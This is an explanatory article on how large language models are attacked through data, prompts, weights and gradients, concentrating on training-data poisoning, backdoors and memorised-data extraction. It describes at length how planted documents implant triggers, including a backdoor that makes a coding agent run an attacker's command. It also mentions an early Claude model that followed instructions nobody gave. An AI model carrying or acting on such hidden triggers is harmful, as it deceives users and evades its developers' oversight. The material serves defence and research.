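# Data, prompts, weights and gradients as the four attackable components of large language models

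## The four components and who can reach them

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its developers adjust billions of numbers to make the program as good as they can at predicting the next piece of text in a very large collection of writing. Chatbots, coding assistants and search tools run on such models, and software agents use them to read mail, edit files and call other programs. Attackers generally want either to make a model behave differently from how its developer intended or to get something secret out of it, such as private text it learned from or the model itself. They pursue both goals through four parts of a model: data, prompts, weights and gradients. This list comes from *Large Language Model Adversarial Landscape Through the Lens of Attack Objectives* (Wang, Walter and colleagues, 2025), a survey from Australia's research agency CSIRO and the University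 of Western Australia.

### Tokens, training and prompts

A program called a tokenizer first cuts text into tokens, which are words, parts of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. The model takes a sequence of tokens and computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal (2025), in *LLM Security*, describe text generation as repeating this step. Software picks a token according to the probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again on the longer sequence, hundreds of times for a page-long answer.

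The weights are the numbers that turn the incoming tokens into those probabilities. They start out random. In pretraining, the developer runs the model over an enormous body of text and, at each position, compares the model's probabilities with the token that actually follows. The loss measures how wrong the prediction was. For language models, it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct token. A probability of 0.25 gives a loss of 1.39, a probability of 0.5 gives 0.69, and a probability of 1 gives 0.

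Developers can use nearly any text they can collect, because the text itself supplies the answers and nobody has to mark them. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the attack taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), cites an estimate that a model with 520 billion weights may need 11 trillion tokens to make the best use of the computing power used to train it. No staff could read that much text, and much of it comes from web pages that strangers wrote.

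A freshly pretrained model continues text but does not reliably follow instructions or refuse harmful requests. Developers train it to do both through fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of examples. For InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant, people wrote example answers for it to imitate. Other people then compared pairs of its answers, a second model learned to predict which answer they would prefer, and the developers adjusted InstructGPT's weights to favour answers that the second model scored highly. Fine-tuning data are also training data, but they are scarcer and more directly shape the behaviour that users see.

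Once training ends, people steer the model with prompts. A prompt is all the text the model receives when someone uses it: the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's request, and any documents the surrounding software adds. Many applications search a document collection for passages relevant to the question and add them to the prompt, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. Answering a prompt does not change the weights, so a bad prompt affects only the uses in which it appears, while a bad training run affects everyone who uses the resulting weights.

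### One training step with one weight

Training consists of a great many small corrections. For each one, software computes the gradient, a list with one number per weight. Each number gives the rate at which the loss changes when that weight rises slightly and the others stay put. The correction is then

new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient

where the learning rate is a small number that the developer chooses to set the size of the step. The minus sign moves every weight in the direction that lowers the loss.

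A model with a single weight *w* illustrates this. Let its output be *w* times the input *x*, let *y* be the target (the right answer), and let the loss be half the squared error, ½(*wx* − *y*)². The gradient is the derivative of the loss with respect to *w*, which is (*wx* − *y*)*x*. Suppose *w* = 2 and the only training example has input 3 and target 9. The output is 6, which is three too low, and the loss is 4.5. The gradient is (6 − 9) × 3 = −9, so raising *w* from 2 to 2.01 should lower the loss by roughly 9 × 0.01, and it does fall, from 4.5 to about 4.41. With a learning rate of 0.1, the new weight is 2 − 0.1 × (−9) = 2.9, and the output for input 3 rises to 8.7. Another step on the same example raises *w* to 2.99.

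Suppose an attacker changes only the target, so that the example falsely pairs input 3 with target 0. The gradient becomes (6 − 0) × 3 = 18, the weight drops to 2 − 0.1 × 18 = 0.2, and the output for input 3 falls to 0.6. An engineer looking for a malfunction in the training software would find none, because only the example is wrong.

The other three components also appear in this calculation. Someone with write access to the file that stores the weight *w* can set it to 0.2 directly, without any training. A participant in joint training can report a gradient of 18 when the correct value is −9, which also changes the weight to 0.2 even though every training example is correct. When people use the finished model, the prompt is the input *x*, so whoever chooses it determines the output for that use without changing *w*.

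Attackers can extract secrets by the same routes. If someone enters the number 1, the output is *w* itself, so a single query copies the whole model. An observer who sees the gradient −9 and knows that the weight was 2 and the input 3 can calculate that the private target was 9. Without the input, the observer can't determine the target, because input 1 with target 11 also produces −9. The gradient of a language model has billions of entries instead of one, which usually leaves much less ambiguity. Gradient inversion, the reconstruction of private training examples from gradients, depends on this.

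The toy model is misleading in how quickly clean data repair it. Starting from 0.2, one step on the true target brings the weight back to 2.72. A language model has enough weights to hold a response to a rare phrase, and because clean text hardly ever contains that phrase, few later examples pull those weights back. That is roughly why a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is in the input, can outlast further training.

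Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal also distinguish between two gradients. Training uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights. Attackers use the gradient with respect to the input to search for inputs that produce an output they have chosen. In the example, this gradient is (*wx* − *y*)*w* = −6, so a slightly larger input would bring the output nearer to 9. "Gradient" alone means the gradient with respect to the weights.

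### What each kind of access allows

An attacker's options depend mostly on what they can get at. Four kinds of access cover most of the published attacks.

| Access | Component within reach | To change behaviour | To extract secrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing text on the web | Training data, and documents that a model may later retrieve | Plant examples, false facts or instructions | Plant instructions to disclose other text in the prompt |
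| Querying the model | Prompt | Get round a refusal | Draw out memorised text, hidden instructions or enough answers to imitate the model |
| Holding the weights | Weights, and gradients for any example the holder supplies | Edit the file or train it further | Copy the model outright, or search it at leisure for memorised text |
| Taking part in joint training | Gradients or weight updates that participants share | Send false updates | Reconstruct other participants' examples |

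Publishing material online requires the least access, since an attacker needs no account or other contact with the developer. But the attacker cannot make a developer collect a particular page, and may wait months for the next training run. Vassilev and colleagues divide this access into control over training data and resource control, the ability to alter documents or web pages that a model will process while running. The distinction is sensible because a page can affect a model through retrieval on the day it goes up. Fine-tuning data are harder to reach from outside, but some developers have built them partly from examples that users submitted.

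Any customer can query a model. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send prompts and read outputs. Services differ in how much control and information they give the caller. Some let the caller adjust how randomly the model picks tokens, and some return token probabilities along with the text. Each extra number a service returns helps an attacker infer the model's internals.

People can get a model's weights by downloading them, if the developer has published them, or by stealing them. Either way they gain white-box access, meaning that they can read the weights and compute gradients. NIST's definition of white-box access also requires knowledge of the training data, so under it a downloadable model with undisclosed training data would count as "gray-box", between white-box and black-box. NIST also rightly includes customers of fine-tuning services among those with control over a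 model, because they change its weights even though they never see them.

Reading a model's weights and changing them are separate capabilities. A person who downloads a model can alter their own copy however they like, including by training away its refusals. That is enough if they want to misuse the model themselves, but to harm other users, they must either persuade them to adopt the altered copy or gain access to where the original is stored.

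Taking part in training is the rarest kind of access. It arises mainly in federated learning, in which participants such as hospitals keep their data and share only gradients or weight updates. Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal describe two arrangements. In the first, a central server collects gradients from all the participants, so whoever controls the server can inspect them. In the second, participants exchange gradients directly, and any of them can spy on its neighbours. A company that trains a model in its own data centre also passes gradients between machines, but outsiders cannot access them without breaking in.

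The phrase "access to gradients" is ambiguous. Anyone with the weights can compute gradients on text they choose and use them to find prompts that defeat a model's safeguards. Those gradients reveal nothing about another person's data. To learn about that data this way, an attacker needs a gradient that someone else computed on private text.

Attackers can move from one kind of access to another. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Natanzi and Tang, 2026) describes a hypothetical attacker who starts as an ordinary user, tampers with a public web page, waits for a model to retrieve it and uses the model's resulting actions to gain further access.

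### How Wang and colleagues draw the lines

In the 2025 survey, data are the datasets used for pretraining and fine-tuning, together with the external knowledge that a system retrieves when answering. Prompts are the instructions that users provide as queries. Weights are the learned parameters that influence the model's decisions, and gradients are the partial derivatives of the loss with respect to those parameters. According to the survey, attackers try to alter these four components to change a model's behaviour or extract secret information.

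Counting retrieved documents as data makes sense from the attacker's side, because attacking a training set and attacking a search index both involve writing a document and putting it where a machine will find it. The grouping is less helpful for anyone trying to repair the damage. A retrieved passage enters the prompt next to the user's question and does not change the weights, so deleting the page ends its influence unless the system has saved a copy. Deleting a poisoned training document after training does not help, because its effect is already in the weights. For this reason, retrieved documents belong with prompts. The developer's hidden instructions belong there too, but the survey's definition of a prompt omits them, even though its discussion of prompt extraction is about stealing them.

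The word "alter" also describes only half of the attacks, because someone can copy a weights file or record the gradients that pass through a server without altering anything.

The survey's table of example attacks lists each one's objective, component and technique, but it classifies gradient leakage differently from the text. The table puts it under model extraction, which Wang and colleagues define as replicating a model by querying it extensively, while the text puts it under model inversion, the reconstruction of training data. The text is right, because in the usual version of the attack the attacker already has the model's weights and recovers somebody's private training examples.

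Another odd row in the table covers membership inference, which means finding out whether a given record was in the training set. It lists data as the component and weight poisoning as the technique. The survey's text describes a matching attack in which the attacker tampers with a pretrained model and a victim fine-tunes it on private data. The tampered model then exposes those data at a much higher rate than a normal one would. The attacker acts on the weights to get at the data. The table seems to use "component" for what the attacker acts on in some rows and for what the attacker wants in others. Anyone using the four-way division has to keep these meanings apart, and who could carry out an attack depends on the component the attacker acts on.

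### Dividing attacks by stage or by aim

Other researchers sort the same attacks by when they happen. Natanzi and Tang use eight stages: data collection, pretraining, post-training alignment (fine-tuning for helpfulness and safety), packaging and supply chain, retrieval and memory, prompting, tool use by agents, and deployment with maintenance. Their best argument is that a defender learns very little from the word "poisoning" alone. An attacker might poison pretraining text, safety examples, a search index, an agent's saved memory, a tool's description or the test set meant to catch the problem, and each case requires a different response from a different team.

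*A Security-Oriented Lifecycle Model for Large Language Model Systems* (2026) uses an even more detailed division, with nine stages for the model alone. One stage covers what developers do to finished weights, such as quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer digits to save memory. A model can look harmless at full precision but misbehave once quantised. A division by component puts both this attack and crude overwriting of the weights file under "weights", without distinguishing when they happen.

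The eight-stage scheme has no place for gradients. One of its attacker types can supply "model updates", which covers sending false ones, but its table of stages has no entry for private text that leaks through the gradients participants share. The omission is understandable in a survey about deployed applications, but hospitals planning to train a model together would not find one of their main privacy risks there.

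The third approach sorts attacks by the attacker's aim, and Wang and colleagues organise most of their survey this way. Their headings are privacy breach, integrity compromise (wrong or biased output), availability disruption (a slow or unusable service) and misuse (output that the developer meant to prevent). Only the privacy heading covers extracting secrets, while the rest cover ways of changing behaviour. NIST's taxonomy uses nearly the same four aims for generative models, and also classifies attacks by learning stage and by the attacker's capabilities and knowledge. Knowing the aims helps an organisation see what it could lose, but is a poor guide to what it should fix, because one weakness can serve all of them. NIST's index, for example, lists prompt injection under each of its four aims.

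NIST leaves attacks on the computers that host a model, including the theft of a weights file from a server, to ordinary cybersecurity. For predictive models, it covers false updates in federated learning but confines privacy attacks to those on deployed models, which excludes the reading of gradients during training. The March 2025 edition is the latest final one. On 9 November 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft successor that concentrates on agents and has a separate index of attacks on them, with comments open until 18 December.

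Some classifications have fewer components. Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026), in *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, name two points of entry, data and prompts, and treat the ability to see the weights as part of what an attacker knows. This suits their purpose of formally defining security for agents, but it leaves no entry point for an attacker who edits the weights.

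The four-component division has gaps. A downloaded model often comes with program code that runs when someone loads it, and malicious code there can take over the computer without touching data, prompts, weights or gradients. An altered tokenizer, also outside the four components, changes how the model receives dangerous words. The division also doesn't account for an attack's consequences. Natanzi and Tang observe that the same text can be harmless in an isolated chatbot and dangerous in an agent with permission to write to a database. Some attacks also span two components. To use a backdoor, an attacker typically needs some influence over the training data to plant the trigger and later over the prompt to set it off.

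## Planting documents in training data to change a model

Developers take most of their training text from the web without reading it. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) reports that Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, supplies 97% of the documents available in Dolma 3, an open collection for training language models. Anyone who can get text onto a page that the archive's crawler visits has some chance of getting it into a future model's training data. Poisoning means planting harmful examples in that data.

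### From a web page to a weight

A crawler first downloads the planted page along with billions of others. An extraction program keeps the main text and discards menus and other boilerplate. Filters then drop pages that are too short, too repetitive or in the wrong language, and a classifier drops those it scores as low quality. Software removes duplicates, splits the remaining text into tokens and shuffles it in with the rest of the training data.

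The document later appears in a batch, the group of texts over which the training software averages the gradient before it changes the weights. Like the false target in the one-weight example, the document shifts the weights in its own direction. A batch can hold hundreds of thousands of tokens, so one document barely changes the weights, and the attacker relies on many that shift them in the same direction.

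Most planted text never reaches the training data. Graf and colleagues estimated the losses for comments posted under other people's web pages. They scanned 181,857 archived pages and found comment sections on 3.4%. To avoid tampering with live sites, they swapped their own text into the saved copies and ran those through the extraction and filtering tools behind Dolma 3. Extraction preserved 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of those then passed the filters. Multiplied together, the three shares imply that a planted comment could get through on 0.13% of all pages. That share is not negligible, since Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3.

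The estimate may be too high, because a page with a visible comment section can block automated posting. It also reflects only one developer's filters. Graf and colleagues used the same method to rule out web advertisements as a route, finding that no advertisement text ends up in the extracted pages.

An attacker who knows which sources a dataset uses can target them. Some datasets list web addresses without storing the content, so someone who buys an expired address can change what the next downloader receives. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action*, a 2026 survey, cites a cost of about $60 for poisoning 0.01% of LAION-400M, a collection of captioned images. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens, which it equates with 0.27%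 of the original Dolma collection. That conversion requires Wikipedia to supply about 4% of the collection, which is hard to reconcile with the count for Dolma 3, even allowing for the different edition and unit. The 6.5% figure is therefore safer to rely on than the 0.27% figure.

### Backdoors and triggers

Some poisoning changes a model's behaviour for every user. Graf and colleagues planted text that favoured one company over a rival, and the resulting models favoured that company too when asked to compare the two. A developer who suspects a bias like this can find it by asking the model for such a comparison.

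A backdoor is much harder to find, because the model behaves normally until the trigger appears. The trigger can be a string of characters that nobody types by accident, an everyday phrase, or a stated date. The poisoned documents pair the trigger with the unwanted behaviour, and the model learns how to behave without the trigger from the rest of its training data.

Measuring a backdoor therefore takes more than one number. The attack success rate is the share of trials with the trigger in which the backdoor behaviour appears. Clean accuracy is the share of trials without the trigger in which the behaviour does not appear. Souly and colleagues add near-trigger accuracy, the share of trials with a similar-looking but different string in which the model still behaves normally. If a backdoor scores high on all three, ordinary testing will miss it unless a tester happens to use the trigger.

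### How many documents a backdoor needs

Before Souly and colleagues, researchers generally assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training data. Under that assumption, large models look safe because they train on more text, so an attacker would need to plant more documents. For a model with 13 billion weights and 260 billion training tokens, 0.1% of the data would be 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the length used in their study. Souly and colleagues, mainly at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested whether an attack's success depends on the number of planted documents rather than their percentage of the training data.

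The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch. Each model got about 20 tokens per weight, the ratio that earlier research had found makes the best use of a given amount of computing. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data. To separate the effect of the amount of clean data from that of model size, they also trained the two smaller models on half and on double the usual amount. They ran each of the 24 resulting combinations three times with different random starting conditions, for 72 models in all.

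The planted behaviour, producing gibberish after the trigger, was harmless. According to Anthropic, researchers can measure it directly on a pretrained model, whereas many behaviours that are more dangerous can be measured only after fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues measured it by perplexity, which is *e* raised to the average loss per token. Text with a perplexity of 50 is about as hard to predict as a series of draws from 50 equally likely tokens. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

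With 250 documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size by the end of training, but with 100 the attack failed at every size. The threshold is therefore between 100 and 250 documents. It may be close to 250 for the smallest model, which began to produce gibberish only in the last quarter of training, according to Anthropic's published curves.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. That is 0.00016% of the 260 billion tokens used to train the largest model, or roughly one token in 620,000. The same documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's 12 billion training tokens. The attack worked about equally well on both models, although the concentration differed by a factor of more than 20.

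It is not clear why dilution matters so little. Larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset the extra clean text. The researchers also suspect that a model needs a certain number of weight updates from batches containing poisoned examples. Their evidence comes from a second set of experiments on Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights. In these, the trigger made the model switch from English to German. They varied the share of poisoned examples from 0.1% to 5%, and success again depended on the number of poisoned examples the model had seen. But when they packed many poisoned examples into the same batch, the model needed more of them. This is consistent with their explanation because each batch produces only one update, however many poisoned examples it contains.

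The same pattern held when fine-tuning was used to plant a more worrying behaviour. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests except when the trigger was present. The attack's success depended on the number of poisoned examples, and raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect. Without the trigger, the models still refused harmful requests. The researchers found a similar result when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service.

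Further training on clean text weakened a backdoor. The researchers took Pythia models in which the language-switching attack worked almost every time and trained them on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps. The attack's success rate fell slowly, and the speed depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data. With one mixture, the rate fell faster at first than with another but was higher after 3,000 steps. Because they had compared only three mixtures, they drew no general rule. They also did not test whether a backdoor from pretraining survives the fine-tuning that turns a raw model into an assistant.

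### A backdoor that survives clean post-training

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this for a much more dangerous behaviour, running an attacker's command. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights from scratch, each on 100 billion tokens of web text. Poison made up 0.1% of the tokens, or around half a million short documents.

Each model then went through three stages of post-training on clean data. It learned to imitate example answers, then to favour answers people preferred. Finally, it practised command-line tasks that software could check. The resulting agent carries out requests by typing commands.

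The researchers tried two triggers. One was a rare string, which an attacker would later have to insert into something the agent reads. The other was a type of file path that occurs naturally on the intended victim's machines, so the victim's own request supplies the trigger and the attacker has nothing left to do after planting the documents.

| Model size | Path trigger, any hit in 32 tries | Path trigger, single try | Rare string, any hit in 32 tries | Rare string, single try |
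|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

Hu and colleagues got the 92.7% figure by running the agent 32 times on each request and counting the request as a success for the attacker if the command appeared at least once. The chance of the command appearing on a single run was 50.9%.

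The single-try and 32-try hit rates can differ by more than that. If every try had the same independent chance *p* of a hit, the chance of at least one hit in 32 tries would be 1 − (1 − *p*)³². For the middle model, *p* is 0.109, so the formula gives 97.5%. The measured figure is 51.9%, so the hits must cluster on some requests and in some of the trained models. The 32-try figure matters to an attacker who needs one victim among many, while the single-try figure better reflects one user's risk.

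Every number in the table is an average over three training runs, which sometimes differed widely. For the path trigger, the 32-try figure ranged from 24.4% to 83.5% at 1.7 billion weights, but only from 87.9% to 96.7% at 4 billion.

The control experiments are mostly convincing. After post-training, the poisoned models never produced the command on a standard set of 300 command-line tasks. When Hu and colleagues removed the trigger from the rare-string requests or replaced it with a neutral identifier, the command appeared in at most 0.06% of samples. Models trained without poison never produced it, even with a trigger present. On general benchmarks, the poisoned 4-billion-weight models averaged 58.5% after pretraining, against 58.3% for the clean one, so a capability test would not reveal the poisoning. However, the experiments included no matched set for the path trigger, such as the same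 requests with other companies' paths, so it is less certain how specific that backdoor is to its trigger.

Clean post-training did almost nothing to remove the strongest backdoor. In the model with 4 billion weights, the backdoor's success rate was 92.0% after the first stage, 91.3% after the second and 92.7% after the third. Before post-training it had averaged 30.2%, apparently because the raw model had not yet learned the conversation format used in the test. The post-training was modest, with about 150,000 examples in the first stage and 200 practice tasks in the last. A commercial developer would probably use far more, which might weaken the backdoor further.

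Smaller doses worked much less well when Hu and colleagues tested them, in single runs, on the 4-billion-weight model with the rare string. Cutting the poison from 0.1% to 0.01% of the data reduced 32-try success from 20.0% to 0.8%. At 0.0005%, or 2,500 documents, success was 1.4%, an increase they attribute to noise between runs.

### Whether larger models are easier to poison

The two teams varied different things, so their results don't together support a rule that attacks get easier as models grow. Souly and colleagues enlarged the model and its training data together, kept the number of poisoned documents fixed, and found about the same success at every size. Hu and colleagues found that success rose when they enlarged only the model and left the data and the poison unchanged.

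The findings are compatible. Larger models may pick up rare associations more easily, and extra clean text may dilute those associations somewhat. If so, the two effects would roughly cancel in the first design, and only the effect of model size would appear in the second.

Hu and colleagues also trained a few models on amounts of data scaled to model size, which is closer to how developers train. With 50,000 poisoned documents and the rare string, the 32-try success rate was 0.6% at 0.6 billion weights and 20.8% at 1.7 billion. At 4 billion, with a larger body of clean text, it was 0.8%. These are single runs, and repeated runs elsewhere in the paper vary so much that these results prove little either way. The evidence that vulnerability grows with model size comes from the experiments with a fixed amount of data.

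The number 250 does not carry over either, since 250 documents failed to implant the behaviour at any model size in Hu and colleagues' tests. Their documents averaged about 200 tokens, so 250 held about 50,000 tokens, around an eighth of the amount that produced gibberish. Hu and colleagues were also teaching a more complicated behaviour and measuring it after post-training.

The number of documents is an imprecise measure of how much poisoned text an attacker needs, because documents vary in length. Anthropic points out that an attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one page could make that page longer. Graf and colleagues use the 250-document threshold to calculate that an attacker would have to try to post on between 100,000 and 1 million pages. But their planted comments averaged 37.5 words, so 250 of them would contain far less poisoned text than Souly and colleagues tested, and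 an attacker could need to try many more pages.

In Graf and colleagues' own training experiments, by contrast, larger models lost more of the poisoning's effect during fine-tuning. The researchers poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining tokens with text favouring one company over a rival, then fine-tuned the models on clean conversations. In the smallest model, with 65 million weights, poisoning raised the preference for the favoured company by 18.6 percentage points, and 7.4 points remained after fine-tuning. In the largest, with 1.3 billion weights, the effect fell from 19.0 points to 2.6 after fine-tuning.

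The difference may arise because training on clean conversations changes how a model gives opinions but rarely affects its response to a special trigger. Neither team tested this explanation, and their model sizes hardly overlap. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) adds that sensitivity to poisoning depends on how far training has progressed as well as on model size, so a comparison at one stage may not hold at another.

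Leading commercial models are orders of magnitude larger than any of these. There is no evidence here that their size will protect them, and it is still unknown whether it makes them more vulnerable.

### Poisoned instructions and preferences

Before 2025, much of the research on poisoning language models concerned fine-tuning data, where each example has more influence and experiments cost less. Souly and colleagues report that in 2023 Alexander Wan and colleagues used as few as 100 poisoned instruction examples to make a model treat chosen phrases as negative. *Be Kind, Rewrite* (Halloran and Bhatt, 2026) describes a 2024 attack in which poisoning 0.1% of the instruction data raised the share of negative answers about a chosen subject from 0% to 40%.

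Attackers can also target preference data, the comparisons between answers used to train a scoring model. Javier Rando and Florian Tramèr showed in 2023 that someone who tampers with these comparisons can plant a trigger that makes the finished assistant comply with harmful requests. The attacker doesn't need to put harmful answers in the pretraining text, because the scoring model learns to reward them when the trigger is present, and the assistant is then trained to score well.

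Another influential experiment came in 2024, when Evan Hubinger and colleagues fine-tuned backdoors into models and found that they could survive later safety training, more often in larger models. Hubinger's team did not plant the backdoors during pretraining, so the result left open what an outsider could achieve. Hu and colleagues' work begins to address that question.

Souly and colleagues suggest that an attacker might reach fine-tuning data by infiltrating the contractors who write examples, but they note that the practicality of this approach is less well studied.

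### Defences on the data side

Ordinary quality filters already remove most planted comments, because they remove most pages whether or not they contain one. In a simulation by Graf and colleagues, 5.5% of pages with planted comments passed the filters, compared with 7.2% of pages with the original comments, a difference the researchers did not consider significant. The filters score whole pages, so a planted comment can get through if the rest of the page scores well.

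Filters that look for suspicious text can miss effective attacks. Hu and colleagues compared documents that imitated an agent's conversations with documents that stated the planted rule in ordinary prose. For the path trigger in a model with 4 billion weights, the imitations achieved 3.2% success in 32 tries and the prose achieved 92.7%. A filter that removed fake conversations would have caught only the weaker attack. Souly and colleagues cite another method, which trains a model to give a chosen response without including that response in the data, so a search for the response would find nothing.

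In Hu and colleagues' rare-string runs, removing 90% of the poisoned documents would have cut the attack's success rate from 20.0% to 0.8%. This is a little more encouraging than their conclusion that a filter would need to catch nearly all of them. An imperfect filter could make this kind of attack much less reliable, although an attacker can respond by planting more documents. A partial filter would help less against the gibberish attack, which needs few poisoned documents to succeed.

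Checking where text came from may be more promising than judging its content. Graf and colleagues propose that developers remove comments or filter them separately, give less weight to pages with open submission forms, and compare successive copies of a page to see what strangers have added. Website owners can help by requiring logins and limiting how fast people post. These measures would considerably reduce what attackers can plant through comments, but they would also discard some useful text. They would do little to stop an attacker who writes and hosts their own convincing pages.

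Developers can also have another language model rewrite the training text before they use it. Halloran and Bhatt tested this on fine-tuning data, with five known backdoor attacks and four models with 1 to 8 billion weights. Without a defence, the attacks succeeded 74.6% of the time on average. The success rate fell to 30.7% when the rewriting model also received similar examples known to be safe, but was at least 40.2% without such examples. With defences that work during or after training, it was between 49.0% and 71.5%. The best of these later defences, which screens tokens as the model generates them, slightly outperformed rewriting on one of the four models, but it multiplied the total running time by about seven, while the best rewriting method increased it by 38.5%.

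Halloran and Bhatt also prove that, under their assumptions, supplying safe examples makes a benign rewrite more likely. The proof does not quantify the increase, and an attack that still works three times in ten is a serious problem. They did not test the method on pretraining data, which is much larger in volume.

Rewriting also preserves meaning, which limits what it can remove. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting eliminated gibberish but kept about two-thirds of planted claims about the world. Hu and colleagues' most effective documents presented a rule as a fact, so they might also survive rewriting, but neither team tested this.

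Further training on clean data does not reliably remove the effects of poisoning. It gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor and removed most of the bias in Graf and colleagues' larger models, but left the path-triggered backdoor almost intact. A developer who knew which documents were responsible could delete them and retrain from the start, but few could afford to do that often, and the documents are hard to identify. Hu and colleagues therefore recommend checking an agent's actions before they run and limiting what it is allowed to do, defenses that work whatever the trigger is.

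Anthropic calls poisoning "somewhat defense-favored", because the attacker has to commit to the documents first and the developer can then inspect both the data and the finished model. This advantage depends on the developer actually inspecting them, and it shrinks when the data run to trillions of tokens and nobody knows what to search for.

### Whether anyone has poisoned a production model

There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of someone changing a widely used language model's behaviour by maliciously poisoning its training data. *Known Attacks and Their Impacts on AI Systems*, a catalogue from Japan's AI Safety Institute (2026), cites research papers in its entries on data poisoning.

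The clearest real example was an accident. Anthropic's system card, or safety report, for Claude Opus 4 describes an early version of the model that sometimes referred to a fictional company and followed instructions nobody had given it. Anthropic traced this to about 150,000 transcripts from one of its own published experiments, which had ended up in the pretraining data without the instructions that explained the fictional setting. Extra training removed most, but not all, of the behaviour. Anthropic now puts machine-readable markers in the transcripts it publishes so that developers can exclude them from training data. The episode shows that public text can change a commercial model in specific and unintended ways, although it involved hundreds of times more documents than the gibberish experiment.

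People are deliberately trying to corrupt models' training data. In January 2026, a campaign called Poison Fountain began asking website owners to feed faulty code to AI companies' crawlers. Landymore (2026), in *Engineers Deploy "Poison Fountain" That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*, reported that it was unclear how many would join or how easily the companies could filter out the material. No effect on any model is known.

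Several supposed successes probably did not involve training. AdNews' *Poison groups are 'lobotomising' AI systems* (2026) describes a Reddit group with 46,000 followers and a false story, repeated in an AI search summary, that the US president had died of rabies. Schneier on Security's *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes a writer who published a page about an invented hot-dog-eating championship for technology journalists and declared himself the best. Chatbots repeated the claim within 24 hours. Pretraining takes far longer, so the chatbots almost certainly found the page through a live search and read it as part of the prompt.

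The lack of a confirmed case is weak evidence that none exists. A good backdoor does not show up in ordinary tests, and the developers of the leading commercial models rarely publish their training data, so outsiders cannot search it for planted documents. Anthropic could trace its 150,000 transcripts because it had written them, but a developer who discovered strange behaviour of unknown origin would find it hard to establish whether anyone had planted the cause, and who.

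## How training data leaks out of a finished model

A finished model stores some of its training text closely enough to reproduce it, even if nobody planted it there. Researchers call this memorisation, and an attacker can exploit it in two ways. In extraction, the attacker gets the model to output the stored text. In membership inference, the attacker already has a text and tries to find out whether the developer trained the model on it. This can reveal private information. If a clinic fine-tuned a model only on notes about patients with HIV, anyone who learns that a person's note was among them learns that the person has HIV.

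### Why models store text word for word

Training reinforces whatever lowers the loss, including memorization. For most sentences, the model does best by learning grammar and facts that also help with other sentences. But no general rule predicts the digits of a phone number, so the model can only get them right by storing them. A number that appears once may leave no lasting trace, but the effects of repeated appearances add up, as they do with planted documents.

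In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022), Carlini, Lee and colleagues measured how much training data the GPT-Neo models, open models with 125 million to 6 billion weights, had memorised. They gave each model the beginning of a passage from its training data and checked whether it produced the next 50 tokens exactly. Memorisation rose steadily with the logarithm of three quantities: model size, the number of times a passage was repeated in the data, and the length of the prompt. A tenfold increase in model size raised the share of passages completed by 19 percentage points. The largest model completed 33% of the passages after a 50-token prompt and 65% after 450 tokens, so some text can be extracted only by someone who already has much of the document.

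The sample deliberately favoured repeated passages, so these percentages are much higher than they would be for typical training text. The researchers estimated that the 6-billion-weight model had memorised at least 1% of its whole dataset. They also ran the test on GPT-2, which was trained on a different dataset. It completed about 6% of the passages, mostly number sequences and stock phrases, while a GPT-Neo model of similar size completed 40%. Most of GPT-Neo's completions therefore came from memory rather than skill at prediction.

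According to *Merlin* (2026), a 2024 study found that near-duplicates add to memorisation about 0.8 times as much as exact duplicates. *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (2025) reports a similar effect for email addresses that had no exact duplicates in the data. After further training, a model began to reproduce 177 addresses. When the researchers removed text containing the names in those addresses and repeated the training, the model reproduced only 10 of them. Documents about other people with similar names can thus make a person's address easier to extract.

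### Telling memory from a good guess

A chatbot that repeats a sentence from a novel because the user has just typed it shows nothing about its training. Short matches are also poor evidence of memorization, since a capable model will often produce common phrases without having memorized them. Researchers usually require a match of at least 50 tokens, or about 37 words. Even a model that gives each correct token a 90% chance will produce all 50 only about 0.5% of the time, because the probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

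In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) propose a stricter check, which is to also run the same test on similar text that the model cannot have seen. They tried this on OLMo 2, an open model with public training data. Given the beginning of a Wikipedia passage from that data, the 32-billion-weight version reproduced the next 10 tokens 7.54% of the time. For comparable passages outside the training data, the rate was 1.84%, so about a quarter of the apparent memories were correct guesses.

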